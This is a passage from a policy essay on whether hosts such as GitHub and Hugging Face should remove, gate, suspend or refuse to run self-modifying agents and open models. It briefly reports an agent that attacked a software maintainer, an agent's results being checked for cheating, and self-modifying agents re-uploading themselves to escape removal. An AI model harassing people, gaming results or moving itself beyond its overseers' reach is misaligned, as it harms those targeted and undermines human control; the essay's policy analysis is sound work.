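Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people want a particular agent, and 100 of them are experts who will get it whatever happens. If GitHub removes it and 80% of the others lose interest, 1,980 casual users and the 100 experts remain, a drop of 79%. The risk of an accident also falls by 79% if every user is equally likely to cause one, but the risk of serious damage doesn't fall at all if only the experts could do it.

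Sexual deepfakes fit the first pattern fairly well, since thousands of ordinary people make them and each picture can hurt someone. A skilled team that wants an agent for breaking into banks fits the second. Self-modifying agents could cause trouble in both ways. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, seems to have been more careless than determined. Friction may deter people like that, because they use whatever is popular and easy to install.

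MacCarthy similarly argues that banning models would push them into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies would avoid them. He also points out that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them. The comparison is only partly convincing. Unlike a gun, a model can be copied for free. Police also enforce the ban on abuse images by arresting people who possess them, so a rule that worked only through Hugging Face would be much weaker.

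No published study appears to have measured how many fewer people use an agent or a model after a host removes it. The nearest figures are counts of copies. About a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted turned up on Hugging Face within two months. The other nine tenths may have stopped circulating, or people may have kept them elsewhere. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, so that tenth could account for far more than a tenth of the use.

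*Video Deepfake Abuse* also notes that some models that broke the rules stayed accessible after removals. To measure friction properly, a researcher would need to know how many people ran a tool before and after its removal, and how many similar people kept using a tool that no host had acted against. Hosts' download counts could help, but they would omit downloads from private copies.

An agent that can rewrite its own code could also make moving to a new host easier, because it can probably upload the code itself, although a human may have to create the account.

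### Removing, gating, suspending or refusing to run

If a host did decide to restrict a self-modifying agent, it would have four main options. The table applies them to inbox-helper.

| Option | What it would prevent | Easiest way round it | Cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the code or model | New downloads from that host | A copy on another host | They lose the files, and often the bug reports and discussions |
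| Gating it | Anonymous downloads | A copy from an approved user | They wait, and may get refused |
| Suspending the owner's account | New updates, and anything the agent does through the account | A new account | The owner can lose unrelated projects |
| Refusing to run it | Use of the host's computers | A home computer or rented server | They lose a free or convenient service |

Hosts have the most control over whether an agent runs on their own servers. GitHub can see how much computing time an agent uses and how often it starts new jobs, so it can act on what the agent does instead of guessing from the code. If GitHub refuses to run the agent, researchers can still read the repository and run the agent in a sandbox elsewhere. But refusing wouldn't have affected inbox-helper or the Darwin Gödel Machine, because neither ran on GitHub.

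Gating works better for weights than for code. Whoever controls the first release of a large model has some power over its spread, while gating a harness achieves almost nothing because anyone can email a copy. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that gates often require only a username and email address. A scheme like Feldman and colleagues' would make it harder to lie, but it would also exclude some honest people, possibly including hobbyists with no university or employer to vouch for them.

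Suspending an account makes most sense when an agent is using it to harass people or break into systems. Suspension would have stopped the agent MJ Rathbun from posting on GitHub, though not on its own blog. Suspending an account merely for hosting a repository is harsh, because the owner may have years of other work there.

The case for removal is weakest for a general-purpose agent. Removal takes the code away from people who want to study it, and someone will soon upload a popular harness again. Removal makes more sense for an agent built to attack other people's computers, because hosts already have rules against that purpose. Even then, a host should act early, while there are few copies.

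### Lives at stake, research and private power

People who favour restriction can point out that a host can restore code or a model it was wrong to remove, while nobody can undo a bad release, as *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* emphasises.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* applies this to models that could give substantial help with biological weapons. It argues that releasing them before the world has better defences, such as stricter screening of DNA orders, would cause many expected deaths. Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so a release with a 1% chance of killing a million people would cause 10,000. A barrier that reduced that chance by only a tenth would save 1,000 lives on average, which could justify considerable inconvenience.

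A self-modifying agent can also improve after a host has checked it. A host that tested the first version of the Darwin Gödel Machine would have seen an agent less than half as successful as the best later version. But the later versions appeared on the researchers' own machines, so the host would have had to restrict the first version based on what it might become. Hosts could use the same reasoning to restrict almost any capable coding agent.

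The biological argument is also hard to apply to self-modifying harnesses. It concerns models with a specific, very dangerous ability that a government could test for before release. Nobody has shown that the publicly available harnesses carry a comparable risk. Until someone does, the argument supports carefully testing and restricting access to the most capable weights much more than it supports removing harnesses from GitHub.

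Removing self-modifying agents would also harm safety research. Because the Darwin Gödel Machine is public, outsiders can repeat the experiment, look for cheating in the results and test whether a sandbox contains the agent. If hosts took such projects down, most of that work would fall to the companies that build the strongest agents. University researchers would also lose credit toward promotion, because committees often reward open code and weights but seldom reward running an access scheme.

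Restrictions can also hamper defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July 2026 break-in. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* presents this as a lesson about who controls a model. A defender who has to apply for access during an attack may get it too late.

The objection about power would remain even if every removal worked perfectly. GitHub has already banned a security researcher without publishing its reasons. If it could also decide which agents were too dangerous, it could remove a free competitor to a Microsoft product, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the decision was about safety or business. Nvidia would have a similar conflict in the opposite direction.

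Hosts could reduce this danger by publishing the reason for each restriction, setting a deadline for appeals and letting someone outside the company decide them. EU law already requires some of this. A government order has the advantage that developers can challenge it in court, as Tornado Cash's users did, though it took them more than two years to win.
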